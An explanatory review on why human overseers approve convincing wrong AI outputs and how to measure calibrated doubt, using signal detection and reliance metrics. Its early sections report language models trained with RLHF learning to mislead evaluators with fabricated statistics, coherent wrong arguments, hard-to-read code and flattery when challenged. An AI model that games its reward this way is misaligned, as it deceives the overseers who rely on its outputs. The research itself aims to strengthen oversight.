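# Reducing human overseers' overconfidence when they judge AI outputs

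## The problem: people approve convincing wrong answers

A human overseer reads an AI output, such as an answer, a program or a summary of a medical visit, and decides whether it goes into use, earns a reward in training or leads to an action. An overseer who accepts a wrong output makes a false approval. Overseers make many false approvals when the wrong output is well written, and they often feel sure of their judgment. Psychologists, interface designers and AI safety researchers have tried to correct this with set questions, forced pauses, warnings, payments and help from other AI systems. They want overseers to doubt wrong outputs more, which is harder to achieve than making them more doubtful in general.

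Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the problem in an experiment on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for turning a raw language model into a useful assistant. Developers first collect people's ratings of a model's outputs. Training requires more outputs than people could rate, so the developers build a second model, the reward model, to predict the rating a person would give. They then repeatedly adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher with the reward model. Correctness affects these scores only through the raters' judgements. If hurried raters tend to approve long, assertive answers, the reward model learns to score such answers highly whether or not they are right, and the language model learns to produce more of them. Its score can therefore rise either because its answers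 have improved or because its wrong answers have become harder to recognise.

### The experiment

Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known right answers. The first used questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset with passages of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The model picked one of two answers and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators from the freelance site Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to judge the answer using the passage and the model's argument. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge whether a Python program solved an algorithmic puzzle, and they could write and run tests. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. They earned more for correct verdicts, and Wen and colleagues had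 used a trial round to exclude people who were careless or agreed blindly with the model.

The researchers ran the question task with two reward models. The general one was based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers, and the task-specific one was based on people's judgments of arguments about QuALITY questions. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to build a reward model for them, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. In a pilot, their evaluators had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

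After RLHF the outputs won more approval and were barely more often correct.

| Setting | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | False approvals among wrong outputs, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
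| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. Evaluators with an error rate of 58.5% did worse than random guessing, which would be wrong half the time on a question with two options.

These figures reflect more convincing errors rather than lazier evaluators. On questions, evaluators used their full three minutes in both conditions, and on programs they spent slightly longer on the outputs from after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Before RLHF, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending option A and end by defending B, or cite plainly irrelevant evidence. Afterwards the arguments were consistent and the invented evidence looked real. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of its "statement and statistics", but the model had made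 up the statistics. Wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators relied on running tests. One such program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's.

Evaluators also rated their confidence on a five-step scale. When the model had been trained with RLHF, they approved more wrong answers to questions with 100% confidence. For programs, the increase was mainly at 75%, perhaps because programmers expect solutions to hard puzzles to contain bugs. Wen and colleagues advise caution with these numbers because they designed the payments to discourage evaluators from answering "unsure". The experiment is therefore good evidence that evaluators approve wrong answers, but only suggestive evidence that they are too certain when they do.

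### A reanalysis

The experiment used Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder models with seven billion parameters each, which are far weaker than the systems in use in 2026, but its set-up is a bigger concern than the models' age. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reran part of the training, and in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* they trace much of the effect to that set-up. The reward model on the question task was not given the passage, so it could not reward correctness and could respond only to how an argument sounded. The language model was given only the beginning of each passage, which in 86% to 88% of cases was too short to settle the question. Under those conditions, training could make the model more persuasive but could not teach it to answer correctly.

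Chandna and his co-authors then repeated the training with the general reward model, but used the newer Llama 3.1, gave the full passage to both the language model and the reward model, and had the language model reason before answering. Accuracy rose above 70%, where the original had stayed near 50%, and the gap between reward and correctness disappeared. The gap was also absent when they kept the newer model and prompts but cut the passages again, although the model then learned little. They accept that the underlying risk is plausible but think the published effect sizes are probably inflated. Wen and colleagues replied that they had left out information by design, because real raters with little time do not read long sources either.

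The reanalysis covers only one of the three settings and involved no human evaluators, but it seriously weakens the claim that ordinary, competently run RLHF produces outputs like these. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides less direct evidence on that claim. In that study, RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to above 80%, and on a benchmark of political questions it increased weasel words by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%. The study measured misleading language but did not count how many people it misled.

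For the study of overseers, though, how people judged the outputs matters more than where the outputs came from. Experienced readers, with the passage in front of them and money at stake, approved roughly two-thirds of the trained models' wrong answers. They had also approved more than 40% of the untrained models' wrong answers, a figure that no flaw in the RLHF code could have affected.

### Who the overseers are

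Paid raters work closest to training. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that OpenAI has thousands of contractors improving its models, and that some lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Many raters work fast and outside their field. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reprints a Guardian report on thousands of contract workers who rate Google's AI products. One rater quoted in the report had dozens of tasks a day and ten minutes for each. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, Google told its outsourcing firm in December 2024 that raters should no longer skip prompts beyond their expertise. Google told the Guardian that such ratings help to measure its systems but do "not directly impact our algorithms or models", according to Futurism's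 *AI Grunt Work*. If so, a Google rater who approves a wrong answer distorts a measurement but not the training reward.

Most overseers judge AI outputs as part of another job. Programmers review code written by AI, clinicians sign notes it has drafted, and fact-checkers and editors pass claims it has supplied. A growing group approves actions that an AI agent proposes, such as deleting a folder or sending a payment. Giving approval may be a small part of the working day, but the mistakes are sometimes embarrassing. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, cite lawyers who filed a court brief with six cases that a language model had invented.

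Ibrahim and colleagues use the word overreliance for following an AI system when it is wrong; underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Both describe what people do, while overconfidence concerns what they believe about their own judgments. People are overconfident when their average stated confidence is higher than the share of judgments they get right, as when a code reviewer is 90% sure of each of a hundred verdicts and seventy turn out correct. People can overrely without being overconfident. For example, a rater with a minute left may approve a wrong answer while doubting it, and knowing their own judgment better won't help unless they can act on the doubt.

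Two biases contribute to false approval. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and give too little attention to contrary information. For example, a pharmacist approves the dose that the software proposes even though the patient's chart, open on the same screen, records kidney disease. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice and favour information that supports an existing belief, whether or not a machine is involved. For example, a fact-checker who already thinks a claim is true searches for articles that repeat it and stops after finding two. An AI answer can trigger both biases. The reader may accept it because it comes from a machine and, once they half believe it, look for information that supports it.

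### Why better models do not remove the problem

As AI systems make fewer mistakes, people approve fewer wrong answers, but their oversight can also become less effective. Suppose a model gets 20 of every 100 answers wrong and its overseer misses half of the errors. A better model gets four wrong, and the overseer misses three. False approvals have fallen from ten to three, but the overseer now reads 96 correct answers and catches only one error. Oversight has become nearly useless as a safeguard just when people are inclined to give the system longer and more important tasks.

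Training and testing remove the blatant errors first, so those that remain are also likely to be harder to see. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that language models present invented content in the same fluent and confident language as facts. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* raises the possibility that people will stop checking once the answers are right often enough. Challenging the model doesn't reliably help. Axios describes a Harvard study in which professionals at the Boston Consulting Group tried to expose mistakes in a model's output. The more they challenged the model, the more its replies used persuasion, including flattery.

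*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows how persuasive current models can be, through four experiments in which AI systems or humans tried to persuade 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 percentage points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment on donations to Save the Children, AI had more than three times the effect of professional canvassers.

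The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the volume of text they produce. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI to human length and speed, it lost its lead over debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners could hardly tell how much of what they heard was false. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

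These conversations were about politics, with systems instructed to persuade, whereas a rater checking a program has a narrower question and can sometimes test the answer. Most of the change in opinion had also faded when the researchers contacted participants again, a median of ten months later. That is only slightly reassuring for oversight, because an approval takes effect when it is given. The correlation of 0.05 is more troubling, because participants were free to be suspicious and their suspicion had almost nothing to do with the facts.

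One response is to help the overseer. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems that know more than they do, usually with AI assistance. For example, a second model might list suspected flaws in a long proof, so that a judge who could not check the whole proof can check each suspected flaw. But the overseer must then judge the assistant's outputs too, and those can also be convincing and wrong. The other response is to change how the overseer judges, by adding a question, a delay or a warning at the moment of approval.

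Reducing false approvals is not enough for an intervention to succeed. Suppose a rater approves 90% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones. A stern warning might lower these figures to 80% and 55%, making the rater stricter but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If a different intervention lowered them to 88% and 40%, the rater would reject many more wrong answers and only slightly more right ones. Can any intervention do that for people who judge convincing AI outputs, and would the effect last after a hundred approvals?

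## Telling calibrated doubt from general distrust

A prompt that reduces false approvals may have improved an overseer's judgment or only made the overseer stricter. To tell which, researchers also have to record how often the overseer rejects correct outputs and, if they are studying overconfidence, how sure the overseer felt.

### Scoring confidence

The basic measure of overconfidence is a subtraction:

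overconfidence = mean stated confidence − share of judgments that are correct

For the code reviewer described earlier, the formula gives 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20, which means the reviewer is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A negative result means underconfidence. Because the formula compares two averages, overconfidence in some verdicts can cancel out underconfidence in others, so a reviewer can score zero while being most confident in the verdicts that are most often wrong.

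The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier devised for weather forecasts, avoids this by scoring each judgment separately:

Brier score = average of (stated confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a correct judgment and 0 for an incorrect one. Lower scores are better, and a reviewer who always reports 50% confidence scores 0.25. The table compares four reviewers who each get 70 of 100 judgments right.

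| Stated confidence | Overconfidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | 20 points | 0.25 |
| 70% every time | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% on fifty verdicts (45 correct), 50% on fifty (25 correct) | 0 | 0.17 |
| 90% on fifty verdicts (25 correct), 50% on fifty (45 correct) | 0 | 0.33 |

The reviewer who is always 90% sure scores no better than someone who says 50% for every item. Lowering every statement to 70% improves the score to 0.21 and takes no insight into any particular verdict. To improve it further to 0.17, the reviewer has to know which verdicts are more likely to be wrong.

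Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, distinguish metacognitive calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, from metacognitive sensitivity, the ability to be more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. They note that a simple formula can often correct an AI model's calibration afterwards, whereas improving its sensitivity usually means changing the model or its training. Sensitivity can matter more than accuracy to the person being advised. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and always follows whichever answer is more likely to be right, their own or the AI's. By Li and Steyvers's formula, this person reaches about 77% with an AI that is 75% accurate but whose confidence is a poor guide to its errors. The person reaches about 81% with an AI that is only 70% accurate but much more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. An experiment in which 110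 people judged which colour of dot was most common in a noisy animation supported the theory.

### Discrimination and the approval threshold

Many approvals are a single click that doesn't record how confident the overseer was. Even then, signal detection theory can be used to tell whether an overseer's judgment has improved or they have only become stricter. Tom Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* traces the theory to studies of radar operators in the Second World War, who had to decide whether a blip was a plane or static. They could catch more planes by raising the alarm more often, without getting any better at telling planes from static.

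For an overseer, the theory assumes that each output makes an impression of being more or less correct. Right outputs make a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, since some wrong outputs look excellent and some right ones look odd. The overseer approves everything above a certain point, the approval threshold. Let H be the share of right outputs that the overseer approves and F the share of wrong outputs that the overseer approves. Then:

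d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The first measure, d′ ("d-prime"), expresses discrimination as the distance, in standard deviations, between the average impressions that right and wrong outputs make. It is zero for someone who cannot tell them apart. The second, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. It is negative for a lenient overseer and positive for a strict one.

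Suppose an overseer approves 95% of right outputs and 70% of wrong ones. Since z(0.95) is 1.64 and z(0.70) is 0.52, d′ is 1.12 and c is −1.08. A "distrust prompt" then makes the overseer stricter without providing any information about the outputs, and false approvals fall to 50%. Because d′ stays at 1.12 and z(0.50) is zero, z(H) must be 1.12, so the overseer approves only 87% of right outputs. An "error-spotting prompt" also cuts false approvals to 50%, but by making errors easier to see, and the overseer still approves 95% of right outputs.

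| | Right outputs approved | Wrong outputs approved | d′ | c | Accuracy if 50% of outputs are right | Accuracy if 75% are right | Accuracy if 90% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 95% | 70% | 1.12 | −1.08 | 62.5% | 78.8% | 88.5% |
| Distrust prompt | 87% | 50% | 1.12 | −0.56 | 68.4% | 77.7% | 83.2% |
| Error-spotting prompt | 95% | 50% | 1.64 | −0.82 | 72.5% | 83.8% | 90.5% |

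Subtracting one approval rate from the other, without using the bell curves, is an unreliable way to tell whether an overseer discriminates better. The distrust prompt widens the gap between the rates from 25 points to 37, although the overseer discriminates no better than before. Higham and co-authors warned in 2024 of the same error in research on misinformation, where differences between people's average ratings of true and false items had led researchers to report better discernment that had not occurred. The gap can also stay the same when discrimination gets worse. The stern warning in the earlier example leaves it at 25 points (90% and 65% before, 80% and 55% after), but d′ falls from 0.90 to 0.72.

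A change in c also needs careful interpretation. With the error-spotting prompt, c moves from −1.08 to −0.82 even though the overseer's threshold for accepting an output stays the same. The change occurs because wrong outputs now seem less convincing, which shifts the midpoint from which c is measured. For this reason, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) caution in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* that a shift in such a measure does not prove that people have moved their threshold.

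They also point out that d′ relies on both groups of impressions following bell curves of equal width. If the widths differ, a change of threshold alone can alter d′. Researchers can avoid this assumption by having overseers rate each output on a scale, such as 1 to 7. They can then treat every point on the scale as a possible threshold, calculate H and F for each, and plot the pairs as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right output gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

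Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to the human overseers that laws and ethical guidelines require for high-risk AI. On their account, the overseer's job is to detect inaccurate or unfair outputs. Features of the task, the system and the person can affect the overseer's sensitivity (the ability to tell faulty outputs from sound ones), response bias (a general leaning towards one verdict) or both. An instruction to be careful may only raise the threshold for accepting any output, whereas a link to the passage that an answer misquotes gives the overseer new evidence.

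### How the share of wrong outputs changes the verdict

The accuracy columns in the table come from one more formula, where p is the share of outputs that are right:

accuracy = p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − F)

The distrust prompt appears to work when half the outputs are right, raising overseers' accuracy from 62.5% to 68.4%, but it lowers accuracy from 78.8% to 77.7% when 75% are right. Among 400 outputs of which 75% are right, the prompt prevents 20 false approvals but adds about 24 rejections of right outputs. Once more than about 71% of outputs are right, the prompt lowers accuracy, and the drop grows as the model improves.

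An intervention that only increases distrust of AI can raise people's accuracy in a laboratory experiment but lower it at work, if the AI is right more often there. Researchers often show participants equal amounts of right and wrong advice, because an experiment with few errors yields little data about how people handle them. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used a model that was 86% accurate but picked test items on which it was right exactly half the time. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, also gave good and bad advice at equal rates, and they warn readers against taking the resulting accuracy as realistic.

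Experimenters can reduce the problem by reporting H and F separately, so that readers can insert the error rate of their own system. This doesn't fully solve it, because people may also become less watchful when errors are rare.

When 75% of outputs are right, the overseer in the example would gain almost no accuracy by changing their threshold. The most accurate threshold for a d′ of 1.12 is c = −0.98, which is close to the overseer's current one, and moving there would add only about 0.05 percentage points. Someone who approves 70% of wrong outputs may therefore be making nearly the best use of weak evidence, even if they look careless. Only getting better at telling right outputs from wrong ones would make them much more accurate.

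### When a higher threshold is worth having

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but in oversight some mistakes are usually worse than others. Rejecting a correct draft of a medical note may waste a few minutes of a clinician's time, while approving a wrong dose may injure the patient. If a false approval is k times as bad as rejecting a correct output, and 75% of outputs are correct, the distrust prompt does more good than harm once k exceeds about 1.2. When 90% are correct, k must exceed 3.7, and when 99% are correct, it must exceed 40. A rater of chatbot answers may never face such a ratio, but someone who approves payments or deletions proposed by an AI agent easily could.

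Suppose approving a wrong output does k times as much harm as rejecting a right one. To minimize the expected harm, an overseer should approve an output only if the probability that it is right exceeds k/(k + 1), which is 83% when k is 5. This rule works only if the overseer's confidence is well calibrated. An overseer who feels 90% sure of outputs that are right 70% of the time will approve them, even though 70% is below the threshold.

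With k at 5 and 75% of outputs right, the overseer in the example would do best to be far stricter than the distrust prompt requires, approving only 54% of right outputs and 15% of wrong ones. If rejecting a right output counts as one unit, mistakes over 400 outputs would then total 215 units. The total is 365 with no prompt, 289 with the distrust prompt, and 265 with the error-spotting prompt if the overseer stays as lenient as before. So when false approvals are harmful enough, strictness alone can lower the total more than a real gain in discrimination. But someone would have to redo or recheck nearly half of the right outputs.

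### When people answer first and then see the advice

Many experiments do not ask people to approve anything. Participants answer a question, see the AI's advice and answer again. Schemmer and colleagues favour this design because a correct final answer says little about how a person judged the advice. The person may have agreed with it from the start. They therefore drop the cases in which the first answer matches the advice, and compute two ratios from the rest:

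relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to correct advice after a wrong first answer ÷ all cases of correct advice after a wrong first answer

relative self-reliance (RSR) = correct first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases of wrong advice after a correct first answer

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance would both be 1 for someone who always knew whether to follow the AI or their own judgment. Low relative AI reliance means underreliance, and low relative self-reliance means overreliance. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person with AI help does better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

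In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 199 people judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Those who received bare advice accepted it 29.6% of the time when it was correct (relative AI reliance) and rejected it 71.9% of the time when it was wrong (relative self-reliance). They therefore gave in to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they accepted correct advice, which suggests that they resisted advice in general and could barely tell correct from wrong. Schemmer and colleagues instead took the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. A second group also saw the words that had most influenced the model. Its relative AI reliance was higher, at 38.9%, a borderline significant difference, while its self-reliance was about the same. Neither group passed the test for appropriate reliance, even though the selection of reviews had lowered the AI's own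 score to 50%.

Bo and colleagues adapt these ratios to advice from language models. They rename the first one relative LLM reliance (RLR), and they count a switch from one wrong option to another as overreliance, a case that Schemmer and colleagues leave out. They then combine the two into an Appropriate Reliance Ratio (ARR):

ARR = RLR ÷ (1 − RSR)

The ratio divides how often people follow good advice by how often they follow bad advice. A value of 1 means that the quality of the advice made no difference to whether people followed it. The hotel reviewers given only the advice scored about 1.05, and those shown highlighted words scored about 1.27.

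The ratio is easy to understand, but greater strictness can raise it. If we treat the approval rates in the worked example as rates of following advice, the ratio starts at 95/70, or 1.36. The distrust prompt raises it to 87/50, or 1.74, without improving d′, and the error-spotting prompt raises it to 1.90. A higher ratio is therefore convincing only if people follow good advice at least as often as before. Bo and colleagues report the two rates separately, and most of the interventions they tested reduced reliance on good advice as well as bad.

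For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses that a jar holds 300 beans, hears 500 from the AI and settles on 400 has a weight of 0.5. Keeping the first guess gives 0, and adopting the advice gives 1. A weight above 1 means the person overshot the advice, and a negative weight means they moved away from it. Because the formula divides by the gap between the first guess and the advice, a small gap can produce an extreme weight. One participant in Bo and colleagues' study went from 600 to 4,480 after hearing 544, for a weight of −69.3, and the researchers excluded weights above 5 or below −5.

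The measure describes how far people moved towards the advice, but not whether they should have. To judge that, Bo and colleagues had to compare the advice with each participant's first guess, because even advice that is far too low can improve an estimate that is lower still. They also had to decide how much movement counts as reliance. People relied on the advice in 79.7% of trials if any shift towards it counts, but in 32.7% if only near-complete adoption does. A reported rate of reliance on numerical advice therefore means little without the cut-off.

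Researchers don't even share a vocabulary for reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the recent literature, finds three competing views of reliance in use. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) shows how each view labels the same event, in which a person drops a wrong answer for the AI's correct advice. Under the traditional view, this is appropriate reliance. Schemmer and colleagues call it correct AI reliance, and a third school calls it "beneficial over-reliance". The third school uses odds ratios to measure how strongly the AI dominates the final decision.

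Measures that need a first answer have a more serious limitation for approval judgments. A rater facing a long proof or an unfamiliar program often has no answer of their own to compare with the final verdict. The ratios also exclude cases in which a wrong output confirms what the rater already thought, and those may be the hardest errors to catch. Signal detection measures need only the approvals and a record of which outputs were right.

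### Measuring the loss in payoffs

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to calling every accepted error overreliance. A person who follows an AI that is right 95% of the time will sometimes accept a wrong answer, but may still have made a good decision each time. The usual definition can also lead to contradictory diagnoses. When people with AI help score below the AI alone, they would have scored higher by following it more, yet researchers often attribute most of the loss to wrong advice that people accepted.

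They define a person's reliance level as the probability of following the AI when the AI and the person disagree. To judge whether that level is sensible, they compare four expected payoffs:

- the baseline, which comes from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever does better
- the benchmark, which a perfectly rational chooser would earn by picking between the two answers case by case
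- the constrained benchmark, which the same rational chooser would earn if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does
- the real person's payoff

The benchmark minus the baseline is the most that combining a person and an AI could add, and both losses are expressed as a share of that gain. Reliance loss is the benchmark minus the constrained benchmark, and discrimination loss is the constrained benchmark minus the person's payoff. Suppose the baseline is 70 points, the benchmark 90, the constrained benchmark 88 and the person's payoff 74. The possible gain is 20 points. The person loses 2 of them by following the AI too often or too rarely, a reliance loss of 10%, and 14 by following it in the wrong cases, a discrimination loss of 70%.

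Guo and colleagues reanalyzed three published experiments. In one, Bansal and co-authors had given people AI help with questions from a law-school admission test. Explanations had improved results when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, so Bansal's team suspected overreliance. Guo's team confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but found that this hurt their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions hurt their performance far more. An intervention that only taught people to trust the AI less would have addressed the smaller problem.

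The rational chooser is an idealisation. When nearly every question is unique, the method can give the chooser knowledge that nobody could have had, which makes the loss look larger than it is. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more cautious estimate and reached the same conclusions. They also found that an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews could hardly have shown any benefit from human judgment, because the AI was so consistently better than the participants that even a rational chooser would have gained little by listening to them.

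### The same dispute over misinformation training

Research on fake news shows how long general distrust can be mistaken for discernment. In *Bad News*, a free browser game played more than a million times, the player builds a following by spreading misinformation and learns tricks such as impersonating experts and stirring up outrage. The designers hoped that a small dose of manipulation would work like a vaccine. The game seemed to work in early studies, where players rated false headlines as less reliable after playing than before.

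Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used ROC curves to reanalyse five papers on *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. In one typical experiment, the area under the curve, which measures how well players tell true news from false, went from 0.73 to 0.75, a difference that chance could easily explain. A measure of bias towards answering "false" rose from 0.07 to 0.24. The largest study, with 13,564 players, showed a small gain in discrimination, from 0.88 to 0.91, but its true headlines came from major news events and the researchers had invented its false ones, so the two sets were not comparable. Where the true and false headlines were comparable, players became more sceptical of all news and no better at telling true from false.

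Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, found the same with new data. Four student teams ran the experiment with 353 undergraduates, half of whom played *Bad News* and half Tetris. After *Bad News*, belief in false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations and belief in true ones by 0.51, and the area under the curve did not change. The original experiment used 18 false tweets and only three true ones, which made a loss of belief in true tweets hard to detect.

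By contrast, an earlier study of 1,002 people in India found that they became clearly better at telling true headlines from false ones. But all the participants saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so the second set may just have been easier. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham tested 150 people of Indian nationality with the same headlines, switched the order for half of them, and found no such gain. They also make the same base-rate argument about news that applies to AI outputs: people meet more true than false news in daily life, so an intervention that makes them doubt everything would probably do net harm.

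Supporters of the vaccine idea have replied with a much larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) pooled 33 experiments on games and videos, with 37,025 participants, and found better discrimination and no increase in bias. Stafford finds the analysis rigorous but notes that all the experiments come from the same research group. If their false headlines share some unrealistic giveaway, adding more experiments that use them will not remove the flaw. He also points to an independent 2024 study in which interventions against misinformation made people more sceptical of true items as well. The meta-analysis weakens the claim that such training only breeds distrust, but the independent tests of *Bad News* still give little reason to expect more than a small gain from the game.

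Feedback may reduce the side effect. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues added exercises with feedback to the game (*Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*). In one of their experiments, as summarised by Seabrooke and colleagues, discrimination improved by only 0.06 standard deviations, but the shift towards answering "false" was less than half as large as among people who only played the game (0.16 against 0.35). Overseers of AI outputs seldom get such feedback, because a false approval may be discovered much later or never, and few people check whether an output they rejected was right.

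## Why a fluent answer feels right

Signal detection theory starts from the impression an output makes. Psychologists of reasoning have studied where such impressions come from and why people stop examining an answer when they do. Most of their experiments ask people to solve short puzzles themselves, so applying the results to people judging an AI's answers takes some inference.

### How people decide that they have thought enough

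Ackerman and Thompson (2017), in *Meta-Reasoning*, separate two levels of thinking. At the object level, a person does the work, such as planning a route or following a proof. At the meta level, they monitor how the work is going, usually through a feeling of certainty or uncertainty, and use that feeling to decide whether to continue, try another approach, ask for help or stop. Ackerman and Thompson compare this to a thermostat, which monitors the temperature in the background and switches the heating on or off. For example, a code reviewer approves the code if they feel sure after one reading and rereads it if they feel uneasy.

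Because people cannot directly observe whether they are right, they infer it from cues, such as how quickly an answer came to mind and how familiar the subject is. They often don't know which cues they are using, and some cues mislead them. People judge the anagram HIWEN to be easier than HNWEI because they can pronounce it, although it is harder to solve. They are also more confident about logic problems with familiar content, even though their background knowledge can lead them to the wrong conclusion.

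Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook (2011) studied this with a two-response procedure. Participants gave the first answer that came to mind and rated how right it felt, a rating called the feeling of rightness. They then saw the problem again and could take as long as they liked before giving a final answer. Many experiments of this kind limit reflection on the first answer by setting a deadline or having participants hold something else in memory. The stronger the feeling of rightness, the less time people spend rethinking and the less often they change their answer.

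A first answer feels right in large part because it comes quickly. *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency as metacognitive cues*, by Thompson, Prowse Turner and colleagues, reports experiments in which the speed of the first answer predicted how right it felt on two kinds of reasoning problem. According to Ackerman and Thompson, quick answers feel right whether or not they are correct. People can therefore accept a quick wrong answer without rethinking it. Even when they do rethink it, they often end up with the same answer.

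People also stop working on a problem for reasons other than feeling sure. In Ackerman's 2014 model, people demand high confidence at first and settle for less as time passes. Some eventually give answers they are only 20% confident in, even when they could have replied "I don't know". An overseer who has spent ten minutes on a complicated program may likewise approve it without finding any new reason to trust it.

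Once people feel sure of a judgment, they act on it. In experiments where participants decided whether to submit an answer for marking or to treat a fictitious disease, confident participants acted on their judgments whether or not those judgments were accurate.

### Conflict and the bat-and-ball problem

People who make a quick mistake may still get some warning. Metacognitive conflict is the sense that something is off, which arises when an answer that comes to mind clashes with another cue or principle. Much of the evidence for it comes from one puzzle:

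A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together. The bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. When asked what the ball costs, most people answer 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. A common explanation of the error is that people replace "costs $1 more than the ball" with the simpler "costs $1" and subtract that from $1.10.

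Mata, Ferreira and Sherman (2013) set out the standard account, in which the answer of 10 cents always comes to mind first because it takes no effort, and only slower, deliberate reasoning leads to 5 cents. On this account, someone who stops at 10 cents has no other answer in mind that could conflict with it.

De Neys, Rossi and Houdé (2013), in *Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity*, tested whether people who answer "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem notice anything wrong. They wrote a control problem without the phrase "more than", in which a magazine and a banana cost $2.90 together and the magazine costs $2. Subtraction gives the right answer here, so there is no error to sense. If people who answered 10 cents had noticed nothing, they should have been equally confident in both answers, but they were less confident in the wrong one.

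Gangemi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Mancini (2014), in *Feelings of error in reasoning*, measured the unease directly. They gave both problems to 145 students in Italy, replacing the bat and ball with a stamp and an envelope. After each problem, the students rated how strongly they had felt an "unpleasant sensation" of not doing as they should, on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 24 and adapted from one for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Only 30% solved the hard problem, and 100 of the 102 wrong answers were 10 cents. Students who got it wrong scored 16.5 on average, and those who got it right scored 8.8. Both groups scored about 2 on the control problem, so those who failed were not simply more anxious about puzzles in general.

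### Does the unease mean "wrong" or only "difficult"?

The students who solved the hard problem also felt more uneasy about it than about the control problem. Their unease scores rose by 6.4 points, nearly half the 14.5-point rise among those who failed.

Szollosi, Bago and colleagues (2017) found in *Exploring the determinants of confidence in the bat-and-ball problem* that confidence depended on how difficult people thought the problem was and whether they had tried to check their answer. On this account, someone who answers 10 cents may feel less sure because the problem seems tricky and they have not checked their answer, even if they do not sense that it is wrong. This could also explain why students who answered correctly felt less uneasy in Gangemi's experiment, since many of them had probably checked the sum.

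The bat-and-ball experiments show that people who make this mistake feel some unease about it, but not that the unease is specific to errors. This matters for oversight because unease that arises with every difficult output would only make overseers stricter about all of them, including the correct ones.

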